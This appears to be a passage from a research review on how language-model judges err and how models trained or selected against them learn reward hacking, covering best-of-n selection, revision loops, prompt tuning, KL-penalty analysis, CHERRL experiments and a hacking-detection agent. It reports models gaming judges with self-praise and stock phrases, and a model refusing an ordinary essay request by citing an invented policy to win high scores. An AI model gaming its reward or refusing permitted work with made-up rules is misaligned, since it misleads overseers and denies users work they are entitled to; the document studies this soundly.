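The table shows how often each pair of assessors agreed. The second judge was DeepSeek-V3.2. Differences in taste can't easily explain the judge's overall ranking, because two experts agreed on overall usefulness 86.1% of the time. They agreed much less about research suggestions, so the judge's disagreement with them there is weaker evidence of error. Zhao and colleagues think the judges reward fluent, polished text and give too little weight to whether the citations support the claims. When they gave the judge examples of experts' choices, the correlation between its overall ranking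 and the experts' rose from 0.467 to 0.792, which means much of the bias came from how they had set up the judge.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from academic peer review. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares 134 human reviews of 124 unpublished papers with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same papers. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that paid experts well, and most of the papers' authors who answered a survey rated them highly. GPT-5.5, a model from a different family, judged each pair. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it whichever order the two were shown in (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

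GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's review in all 132 pairs where its verdict was consistent. That could reflect a preference the two models share for machine-written prose, so the researchers also asked three former journal editors to judge ten pairs each without knowing who wrote the reviews. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

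The editors had not read the papers, so they could not easily tell whether a criticism was correct. The result is more convincing because a check of the reviews' claims against the papers found errors in 57 of 1,039 assessments of claims in the AI reviews (5.5%) and in 152 of 956 for the human reviews (15.9%). King and Worthington disclosed that they helped create and run the review service. They did not study whether either kind of review led to better papers.

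Here the judge was probably right to favour the machine's text, although its unanimous verdicts may have exaggerated how much better it was. The contrast with *LitReview Arena* may arise because GPT-5.5 is a better judge than Qwen3-235B, or because Claude Opus 4.8 writes better peer reviews than the earlier models wrote literature reviews. A preference for machine prose is a bias only if qualified readers disagree with it, and researchers have to check this for each kind of writing.

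Such a check also has to hide who wrote each text. In *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, 2025), 556 people and a group of language models compared stylistic rewrites with authorship labels that were sometimes false. Both favoured text labelled as human-written, but the models' bias was 2.5 times as strong. The same judge could therefore favour machine prose when authorship is hidden and penalise it when it is labelled as such.

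### Verdicts that don't follow the rubric

A written rubric should limit these biases by telling the judge what to look for, but only if the judge applies it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do this by reversing the criteria. For the ferry story, "the ending follows from what came before" would become "the ending does not follow from what came before". A judge that answers yes to the first should answer no to the second.

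One judge seemed to answer yes or no to some criteria almost regardless of the answer it was grading. In one study, researchers reversed one criterion for each of 1,000 HealthBench conversations and left the answers unchanged. The judge changed its verdict for only 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. In a second test, they kept the criterion and replaced an answer meant to satisfy it with one meant to violate it. The verdict changed in 37.7% of 493 pairs. They also trained a classifier on the text of the criteria alone, and it predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance.

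The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, so newer judges probably do much better. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers. The researchers checked them, but some of the unchanged verdicts may still reflect faulty test items.

Newer judges still have trouble with long lists of rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, describe an AI response that recommended melatonin for a 10-year-old without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged the response for breaking a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when the rule was part of a much longer set. Every model they tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. Prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did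 not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did.

This is a reason to check each criterion in a separate call, despite the cost. But separate calls don't help when a judge gives the same answer whatever the story contains.

### Random and shared errors

Some of a judge's errors are random and change from one reading to the next. If these errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging four independent readings reduces it to 0.5, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.25. Averaging doesn't reduce systematic errors. If a judge adds 1 point to every story with familiar wording, the average of sixteen readings will still be about 1 point too high, and a model trained on those scores can learn to use familiar wording.

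Adding a different judge helps only with errors that the two judges don't share. In *LitReview Arena*, Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts on overall usefulness 60.6% of the time. If DeepSeek-V3.2 had been equally accurate and the two had made their mistakes independently, they would have agreed about 52% of the time (0.606² + 0.394²). They actually agreed 74.7% of the time. Without the experts' verdicts, a developer could easily have taken that agreement as a sign that both were right.

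## How optimising against a judge amplifies its errors

A biased judge does limited harm while a developer only reads its scores. Once the developer uses the scores to choose between texts, even without training a model, the bias affects which texts are kept, and each further round of choosing can increase its effect.

### Picking the best of several drafts

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n drafts, a judge scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The blog essay *On Slop* describes a small test on a paragraph about how improbable a career like Arnold Schwarzenegger's is. The author reduced the paragraph to a list of points, had a model rewrite it from the list five times, and asked a judge to pick the best version. The winning version called a rule of probability "brutal" and ended with "And yet there he is." The author thought it was worse than the original.

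The author then compared human-written text with a model's rewrites, without knowing which was which, and preferred the human text in 90% of cases. The judge preferred it in 5%, so the two could have agreed on at most 15% of the pairs. The test had only one human reader, who had strong views about machine prose, so it doesn't show how often other readers would disagree with the judge. But for this author, asking for more drafts would mostly have given the judge more chances to pick the wrong one.

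A judge can also be moderately accurate overall and still choose poorly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four replies each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, yet picking the reply it scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement of perfect selection over random choice. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts tend to get better replies than others, but recognising this doesn't help a judge choose between replies to the same prompt. Among those replies, the correlation was only 0.27. GRPO also depends on the judge's ability to rank replies to the same prompt, because it compares stories within a group.

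### How bias and noise affect the choice

A judge's score for a text has three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the judge's systematic error, and noise is its random error.

Noise makes the winning draft look better than it is, because a draft is more likely to come first if the judge happened to overrate it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average size of this error:

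overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true quality, and κ is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. Suppose the true quality of the ferry stories and the noise in their scores each have a standard deviation of 1 point. Then σ is about 1.41 and h² is 0.5. For five drafts, κ is 1.16, so the winner's score is on average 1.64 points above the mean, but its true quality is only 0.82 points above. With 16 drafts, these averages rise to 2.50 and 1.25 points. In both cases, selection improves true quality by half as much as it raises the score.

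Bias can do more damage. Suppose 2% of the model's stories end with the sound of the ferry's horn, and the judge overrates this ending so much that such a story always wins. The chance that best-of-n selection returns one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 10% for 5 drafts, 28% for 16 and 73% for 64. A larger set of drafts will usually include more good stories, but it is also more likely to include one with a flaw that the judge overrates.

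*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured this kind of inflation on programming problems, where unit tests show which programs work. Judges from several model families chose between candidate programs, with 16 for each problem and 1,920 in total. Judges from different families overrated the programs they selected. Whether a judge's scores were too high or too low depended on whether its instructions were lenient or strict.

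### Revising a text repeatedly

A developer can also have a judge criticise a draft and a model revise it, then repeat the process. The best-known early test of this, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it, for five rounds. Human readers with a background in the humanities then scored the essays using the same rubric. Each essay had three readers, and no reader saw two versions of the same essay.

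The judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. As the revisions went on, the judge's scores rose well above the readers', and at the last revision the readers' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both saw continued improvement. Readers found that depth, detail and style stopped improving after the first revision or got worse in the last few.

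The same model gave scores much closer to the readers' when it saw one essay at a time, without the earlier drafts and comments. Pan and colleagues also varied how many previous rounds the writer and the judge could see. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the readers', more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

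GPT-4 showed a weaker version of the problem. Its scores were too high, but the readers also thought its later drafts had improved. Both models are old, and the study used only one kind of essay, so its evidence that the problem can occur is stronger than its evidence about how severe the problem would be with current models.

Noise also affects revision if the loop keeps a new draft whenever its score goes up. Suppose a revision makes a story 1 point worse, and the noise in the measured change has a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge will still score the revision higher about 16% of the time. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the average error in those cases is 1.53 points, so the score rises by about 0.53 points on average even though the story got 1 point worse.

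### Tuning a prompt

Unlike a poor revision to a single text, a poor change to a model's instructions affects every text it writes afterwards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that automatically rewrite the prompts of AI agents, mostly for agents that reviewed contracts and other legal documents. One model proposed changes to an agent's prompt, and the system kept those that raised the agent's score.

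In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanation of each problem in a contract with a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the new prompt told the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying the problems didn't change.

The process could also build errors from elsewhere into the prompt. A data-processing bug had marked an agreement as compliant even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the faulty label and counted the report as a mistake. The optimiser therefore deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt.

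In another case, the system was tuning a judge of code quality to match reference scores. The optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning usable scores. The software filled in a 3 out of 5 wherever a score was missing. Since 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system promoted the broken prompt as its best candidate.

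These are one engineer's reports from working systems, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so they can't establish how common such failures are. As with the essays, the search found a change that raised the score but had no measure of whether the work had improved.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares selection, prompt tuning and training. Selection can only return drafts the original model could already write, so it finds a rare exploit only if the model happens to produce it. Prompt tuning produces a prompt that is easy to read, but changing one line can alter the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Training can make a rare habit common on every prompt, and developers can't read the change in the weights. Wahi warns against ranking the three methods by how much they change the model's behaviour, because a judge may overrate something the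 model already does fairly often.

### The best possible response to a biased reward

Training repeats the process of choosing by score many thousands of times. With a KL penalty, it is possible to calculate where this would end if the algorithm worked perfectly. Let p(y) be the probability that the starting model writes the output y, q(y) the probability under the trained model, and r(y) the average reward that the judge gives y. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise the sum, over all possible outputs, of

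q(y) × [r(y) − β × log(q(y) / p(y))]

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is the KL penalty for whole outputs. To find the maximum, define a new distribution by multiplying each output's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β):

q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm of this equation and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × log(q*(y) / p(y)) + β × log(Z)

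Putting this into the training objective cancels p(y), and what remains is

β × log(Z) − β × (KL divergence of q from q*)

Training can't change the first term. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short version of this proof. The result is much older than language models. Physicists know q* as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

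For two outputs, Z cancels, and only the difference in their rewards matters:

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

Suppose the model ends 2% of its stories with the ferry's horn, and the judge scores those stories 0.5 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. If they are otherwise as good as the rest and β is 0.1, the odds of that ending rise by a factor of exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The odds therefore go from 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, to about 3.03, which means about 75% of stories would end with the horn.

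The same calculation applies when the habit makes a story worse. If the horn lowers a story's true quality by 0.3, the judge's error still gives the story a net advantage of 0.2.

| β | Stories with the habit, if it does no harm | Stories with the habit, if it lowers quality by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 19.9% | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 75.2% | 13.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 52.7% |

The habit starts at 2% in every row, so a strong penalty slows its spread but doesn't reverse it. The habit spreads whenever the judge's error is larger than the harm to quality.

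A developer can't put a published coefficient, such as DeepSeekMath's 0.04, directly into this formula, because GRPO rescales the rewards first. Real training may also stop well short of q*, because it can only reinforce outputs that the model writes. A habit that appears in 2% of stories would appear in only about 15% of groups of eight, and in the other 85% the judge's bias towards the horn would have no effect.

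*Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics questions, reports that its developers, like Z.ai, trained without a KL penalty. They removed it because their two graphics processors didn't have enough memory to hold a second copy of the model. Without a penalty, β is effectively zero, and the model maximises its reward by writing only the highest-scoring outputs, however small their lead. The developer then has to rely on other limits, such as the number of training steps.

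### How true quality rises and then falls

The formula predicts which habits will spread, but not whether the stories will get better overall. Early in training, the model may be fixing real faults faster than it picks up habits the judge overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this balance changes, using GPT-3 series models and scores from reward models rather than prompted judges.

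The experiment needed far more labels than the researchers could afford to collect from people, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion weights as the standard of quality. They used it to label which output was better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. Finally, they optimised outputs against a smaller reward model and measured quality with the larger one.

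The smaller model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the true score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n selection,

true score = d × (a − b × d)

and for reinforcement learning,

true score = d × (a − b × log(d))

The numbers a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a is how quickly quality improves at first, and b is how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. If a were 0.8 and b were 0.2, quality under best-of-n selection would peak at d = 2 and return to its starting level at d = 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n selection is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n, so the peak would come at about 150 drafts, while losing the entire gain would take more than 20 million. Few developers would pick from so many drafts, but reinforcement learning changes the model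 a little at every step, and the changes accumulate.

Larger reward models gave better results and held up better against optimisation. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than guessing. When the model being trained had 6 billion weights, it gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked after almost the same amount of change in both.

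In this experiment, the widely used KL penalty made the model stop changing earlier, but it did not improve the true score for any given amount of change. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to ending training early, and warn that the result may depend on their particular settings.

Gao and colleagues think most of the decline in quality came from outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If a reward model has learned to favour length, for example, optimisation can produce answers far longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer helps. Independent, bell-shaped noise in the reward model's scores can't explain the decline, because with only that kind of error, true quality would always rise with the score, though more slowly, as it did for the best of 16 stories.

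Quality doesn't always follow this curve. Wahi cites work on selection in which quality could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the reward's errors. Gao and colleagues treated the larger reward model as correct by definition, so their experiment left out errors that arise when human labels fail to reflect what people want.

A more recent study asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the standard and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The gain in true reward was roughly proportional to

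√(min(log(M), K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log(M), allowing the model to change further brings no more improvement, and may do harm. Data runs into diminishing returns as well. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the largest achievable gain by only about 12%.

Both studies used one reward model to define quality for another. Their results carry over more easily to judges trained on preference data than to a general-purpose model that follows written instructions and was not trained on comparisons for the task.

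### Adding a known bias to a judge

In an ordinary training run, a developer sees only the judge's total score and can't separate its three parts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias themselves. Their system, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), uses two judges. One scores an output from 0 to 1 against a rubric. The other only checks whether the output has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The reward is

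reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The model is trained only on the total reward, but the researchers record both parts, so they can see whether a rise comes from better answers or from the bonus.

They tried four biases: towards particular words, a warm or polite closing phrase, self-praise, and a fixed structure, such as three labelled parts. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on two sets of tasks: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and the medical conversations in HealthBench. Both judges were copies of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Each of the eight runs had one added bias.

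To identify consistently when hacking began, the researchers looked for the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of highest-reward outputs containing the feature reached set thresholds. The bonus threshold was between 0.08 and 0.12, which means that roughly 16% to 24% of outputs were earning the bonus. The threshold for the feature was between 15% and 30%. They tried 12 combinations of these thresholds and took the most common resulting step as the onset.

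Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking. In each of those six, the total reward kept rising after the hacking began, while the rubric score levelled off or fell.

| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
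| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Closings such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The onset is less exact for some runs than for others. The three-part structure spread slowly, so its onset could be anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds. For self-praise on HealthBench, all 12 combinations of thresholds put the onset between steps 460 and 466.

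No hacking appeared in the other two runs, one of which rewarded a polite closing on VerInstruct and the other a fixed structure on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model rarely produced these features on those tasks and would have needed much longer to learn that they raised the reward, but they didn't extend the runs to test this. The two results show that a bias in the judge doesn't lead to hacking within every training run, even when the bonus is worth half the full rubric score.

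### Why some biases take longer to find

The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly a feature is associated with good answers before hacking starts. The researchers counted an answer as good if its rubric score was above 0.5, then divided the odds of the feature among good answers by its odds among the other answers. A ratio of 1 means no association. With a ratio of 0.53, a feature that appeared in 2% of the other answers would appear in about 1.1% of the good ones.

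Within each set of tasks, the model began to exploit the bias later when the ratio was lower. This may be because GRPO compares each answer's score with its group's average. A good answer that contains "empower" scores above that average even without the bonus for the word, so training makes the word more common along with whatever made the answer good. The word then appears in more groups, and the bonus affects training more often. If self-praise appears mostly in poor answers, its bonus has to make up for their lower rubric scores, and many of those answers will still score below the average.

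This explanation is plausible, but six runs are too few to establish it. The pattern is less clear when the two sets of tasks are combined, because the feature with the highest ratio was only the third to be exploited. Even the features the model found first had ratios close to 1, so they appeared barely more often in good answers than in poor ones. The ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is at the start, and a model can't learn to exploit something it almost never writes. The researchers give rarity as the likely reason two biases went unexploited.

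Larger bonuses also brought the onset forward. On HealthBench, increasing the bonus for "feel free" closings from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70. On VerInstruct, the same increase moved the onset for the three-part structure from step 316 to step 262.

Once a habit was established, it usually spread quickly. With the standard bonus of 0.5, "feel free" closings went from 20% to 60% of outputs in 18 steps. But the three-part structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. The researchers think this structure was harder for a small model to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the structure only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for each of the other three features. If they are right, a more capable model would be faster to exploit biases towards features that are hard to produce.

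So a model may not exploit a judge's most obvious flaw first. A bonus for self-praise is easy to spot and forbid, but it didn't matter until more than 450 steps into training. The earlier problems came from a few words and a polite closing, which also appear in many good answers.

### The effect on other tests

The researchers tested each trained model on one benchmark close to its training task and on two general ones. The related benchmark was IFBench, which checks whether a model follows instructions, for the models trained on VerInstruct, and HealthBench itself for those trained on HealthBench.

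| Training tasks | Added bias | Related benchmark | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | IFBench 31.7, HealthBench 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| VerInstruct | None | IFBench 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | IFBench 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct | Structure | IFBench 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | IFBench 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
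| HealthBench | None | HealthBench 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | HealthBench 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench | Polite closing | HealthBench 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | HealthBench 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

On the related benchmarks, every added bias made training less effective. All three biased VerInstruct models followed instructions worse after training than before. The HealthBench models that learned particular words or polite closings still improved slightly, so a developer who only compared scores before and after training would have missed the loss. Self-praise did the most damage on both sets of tasks, even though the models learned it last.

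On Arena-Hard, by contrast, the VerInstruct model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, the highest of any VerInstruct model and slightly above the original model. Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers, and the researchers suspect that some of the learned habits also raised its score there.

WritingBench scores fell in every run, including those with no added bias. This may be because training on medical answers or strict instructions doesn't help with other kinds of writing, or because the rubric judge has biases of its own. CHERRL makes one known bias visible but treats the rest of the judge's score as true quality. To check that assumption, two of the researchers scored a sample of outputs from 24 training steps. Their scores were fairly close to the judge's, differing by 0.095 on average, but a small consistent error could still matter over hundreds of steps.

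### Detecting the onset from training logs

A developer running an ordinary training job doesn't have a separate record of the bonus. Wang and colleagues therefore built an AI agent that looks for reward hacking using only the data such a developer would have: the prompts, outputs, rubrics, total scores and the training step at which the model wrote each output.

The agent first compares outputs from early and late in training and forms a hypothesis about what has changed, such as more closings that say "feel free". It writes and runs small programs to count how often the feature appears at different steps and to check whether it goes with high scores. It then narrows the search to the steps where the feature becomes common, reads high-scoring outputs from around then, and reports when the change began, with the evidence. If no hypothesis holds up, it is supposed to finish without raising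 an alarm.

On the six runs with reward hacking, the better version of the agent was off by a total of 120 steps. Its estimate for the run with the three-part structure accounted for 82 of these; it was late but still within the range given by the different thresholds. On each of the other five runs, it was within 16 steps. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also recognised hacking in every run, but its total error ranged from 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model it used. The error was 198 steps when it used the same model as the specialised agent, so the search procedure itself seems to have helped.

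A simpler monitor did much worse. It judged three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, taking each step separately. It missed the hacking completely in three of the six runs, and giving it the scores didn't help. A single reply that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal, and the problem is visible only in comparison with earlier replies, far fewer of which ended that way.

The agent sometimes found the right step but gave a partly wrong explanation. On the HealthBench run with "feel free" closings, it identified increasing length as the main problem, although it also cited the phrase as evidence. A developer who relied on that explanation might penalise length and leave the real bias in place.

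All six test runs contained reward hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. Each run also had only one added bias, and five of the six biases involved wording that a program can count fairly easily. A model trained to write fiction might learn to resolve every conflict too neatly, which counting words would not detect. The agent cost about 5 cents per run, so a developer could afford to use it throughout training and have a person check whatever it reports.

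## Whether stronger judges, rubrics or panels prevent reward hacking

In the CHERRL experiments, models exploited a bias that the researchers had added to the reward. Ordinary judges also have biases. A developer might try to limit their effect with a larger judge, a judge that reasons before it scores, a detailed rubric, or several judges voting. Each of these helps somewhat, but none has reliably stopped models from raising their scores without doing better work.

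### Larger judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained models against their smaller Qwen3 judges, which had learned to reproduce the scores of the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on about 117,000 prompts of many kinds for up to 1,200 steps. During this training, they used the reference judge only to check whether the rising rewards meant better answers, by having it score the models' answers to 1,000 separate prompts at intervals.

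When the smaller judge gave its score without reasoning, most of the models eventually earned its highest possible score, a 9. By then, the reference judge was giving them low scores. This happened with all three models and with every size of judge, from 1.7 to 14 billion weights. With larger judges, the reference judge's scores peaked higher and declined later. Stopping training at the peak would help a developer, but the training judge's score couldn't be used to find it because that score kept rising throughout.

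A KL penalty didn't prevent the decline either. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B against the largest of these judges with four penalty coefficients between 0.001 and 0.1, and saw similar reward hacking each time.

### Reasoning judges

Reasoning judges at first seemed to prevent reward hacking. Models trained against the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also got nearly perfect scores from their own judge, but this time the reference judge's scores rose too. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps, then much faster.

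The researchers then read 100 outputs from one of these models, a Llama-3.1-8B trained with the 4-billion-weight judge, and found that it consistently used the same trick. It refused the task, citing a platform policy against it. It then wrote a line suggesting that its answer had ended, added a comment praising the refusal, and invented a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. One user had only asked for an essay about which habits to change to become successful.

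In its written reasoning on that essay, the reference judge treated the invented policy as real and the refusal as correct. It gave the essay a 9, even though its instructions were to mark down text designed to win a high score. The judge still missed the trick after the researchers rewrote the instructions to target it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The table includes a second Llama model, which the researchers trained with a pairwise reasoning judge.

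| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% |

A small model that had learned to refuse writing tasks therefore came out ahead of several leading 2025 models at creative writing. The pairwise version instead added requirements that the user had never mentioned and that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to accept them and mark down the other answer for missing them. The models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did worse on this benchmark, so the tricks may depend partly on the starting model.

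### Why the reasoning judges produced a different result

Liu and colleagues changed the judge's training one part at a time. The last column shows how the reference judge's scores had changed by the end of training.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
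| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, imitated brief reasoning | 79.9 | Low |
| 8B, imitated medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Higher, but below full reasoning |
| 4B, imitated full reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitated full reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The two reasoning judges with 4 billion weights differed by less than one point in agreement, yet the reference judge gave low scores to models trained with one and high scores to models trained with the other. The judge with rubrics had the best agreement of all, but models still learned to exploit it. Those rubrics came from the reference judge, so a difference in standards is unlikely to explain the exploitation.

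The judges that led to high scores had all imitated the reference judge's long written reasoning. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that a judge needs detailed supervision of how it reaches a verdict. A less favourable explanation that also fits the result is that a judge that closely copies another's reasoning may copy its mistakes too, so a trick that works on the copy will also work on the original. The other judges were less faithful copies, so the reference judge marked down answers that exploited their particular weaknesses. If so, imitation made the reward hacking harder to detect but no less common.

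The judge's size also mattered. Models trained against a reasoning judge with 1.7 billion weights reached higher peak scores from the reference judge than those trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but their scores still declined afterwards. An ordinary Qwen3-4B that reasoned but had not been trained as a judge soon gave high rewards, while the reference judge's scores improved little.

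### Testing judges against correct answers

An experiment that checks a judge against another language model can't detect errors that the two models share. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, avoided this problem by using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The judge saw a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer. It was asked whether the solution's final answer was right, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no".

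Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, in 12 pairings with eight judges. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights and gave their verdicts without reasoning. In all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance, the judge came to accept more of the model's answers. Accuracy on 200 separate problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, a gain small enough to be chance.

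These are the results for the smaller model, which started at 33% accuracy:

| Judge | Judge's skill | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% to 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% to 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% to 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 59% to 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
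| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% to 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 62% to 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% to 100% | 9% | 0.98 |

Skill here is the chance that the judge, before training began, rated a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The fooled fraction measures how much of the judge's original ability to reject wrong answers was lost:

fooled fraction = (late acceptance rate − initial acceptance rate) / (1 − initial acceptance rate)

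The 7-billion-weight Qwen judge accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers at first and 47% late in training, which gives (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.37.

More skilled judges generally lost less, and within each model family the larger judge lost less than the smaller one. But size predicted losses poorly across families, since three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. Even the best judge accepted nearly half of the wrong answers by the end. In one solution it accepted, every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

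To test whether the judge caused the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so better feedback could have helped it. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which could have been chance. Its failure to improve under the judges may therefore be due as much to the model or the short training as to the judges, though this doesn't explain why its accuracy collapsed under the weakest ones.

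Accuracy on the training problems was misleading. The smaller model's accuracy rose from about 22% to between 29% and 47% with all but one judge. In the four pairings Wang examined more closely, most of this rise came from the model picking its most likely answer more often when sampling at random. When Wang had the model always give its most likely answer, accuracy hardly changed.

### The judge's skill or its lead over the trained model

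Researchers disagree about why weak judges are easier to exploit. Some think hacking depends on how far the judge is ahead of the trained model and gets worse when the judge falls behind. A developer would then have to keep improving the judge as the trained model gets better. Others think hacking depends on how good the judge is, whichever model it scores, in which case a sufficiently good judge could train much stronger models.

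Kenton and colleagues, who proposed debate as a defence, are the main source for the first account. They had their judge solve the mathematics problems to confirm that it was weaker. The model in training started slightly below the judge's level and quickly passed it. They also found that hacking began sooner with an even weaker judge. But weakening a judge lowers both its skill and its lead over the model in training, so that result fits both accounts.

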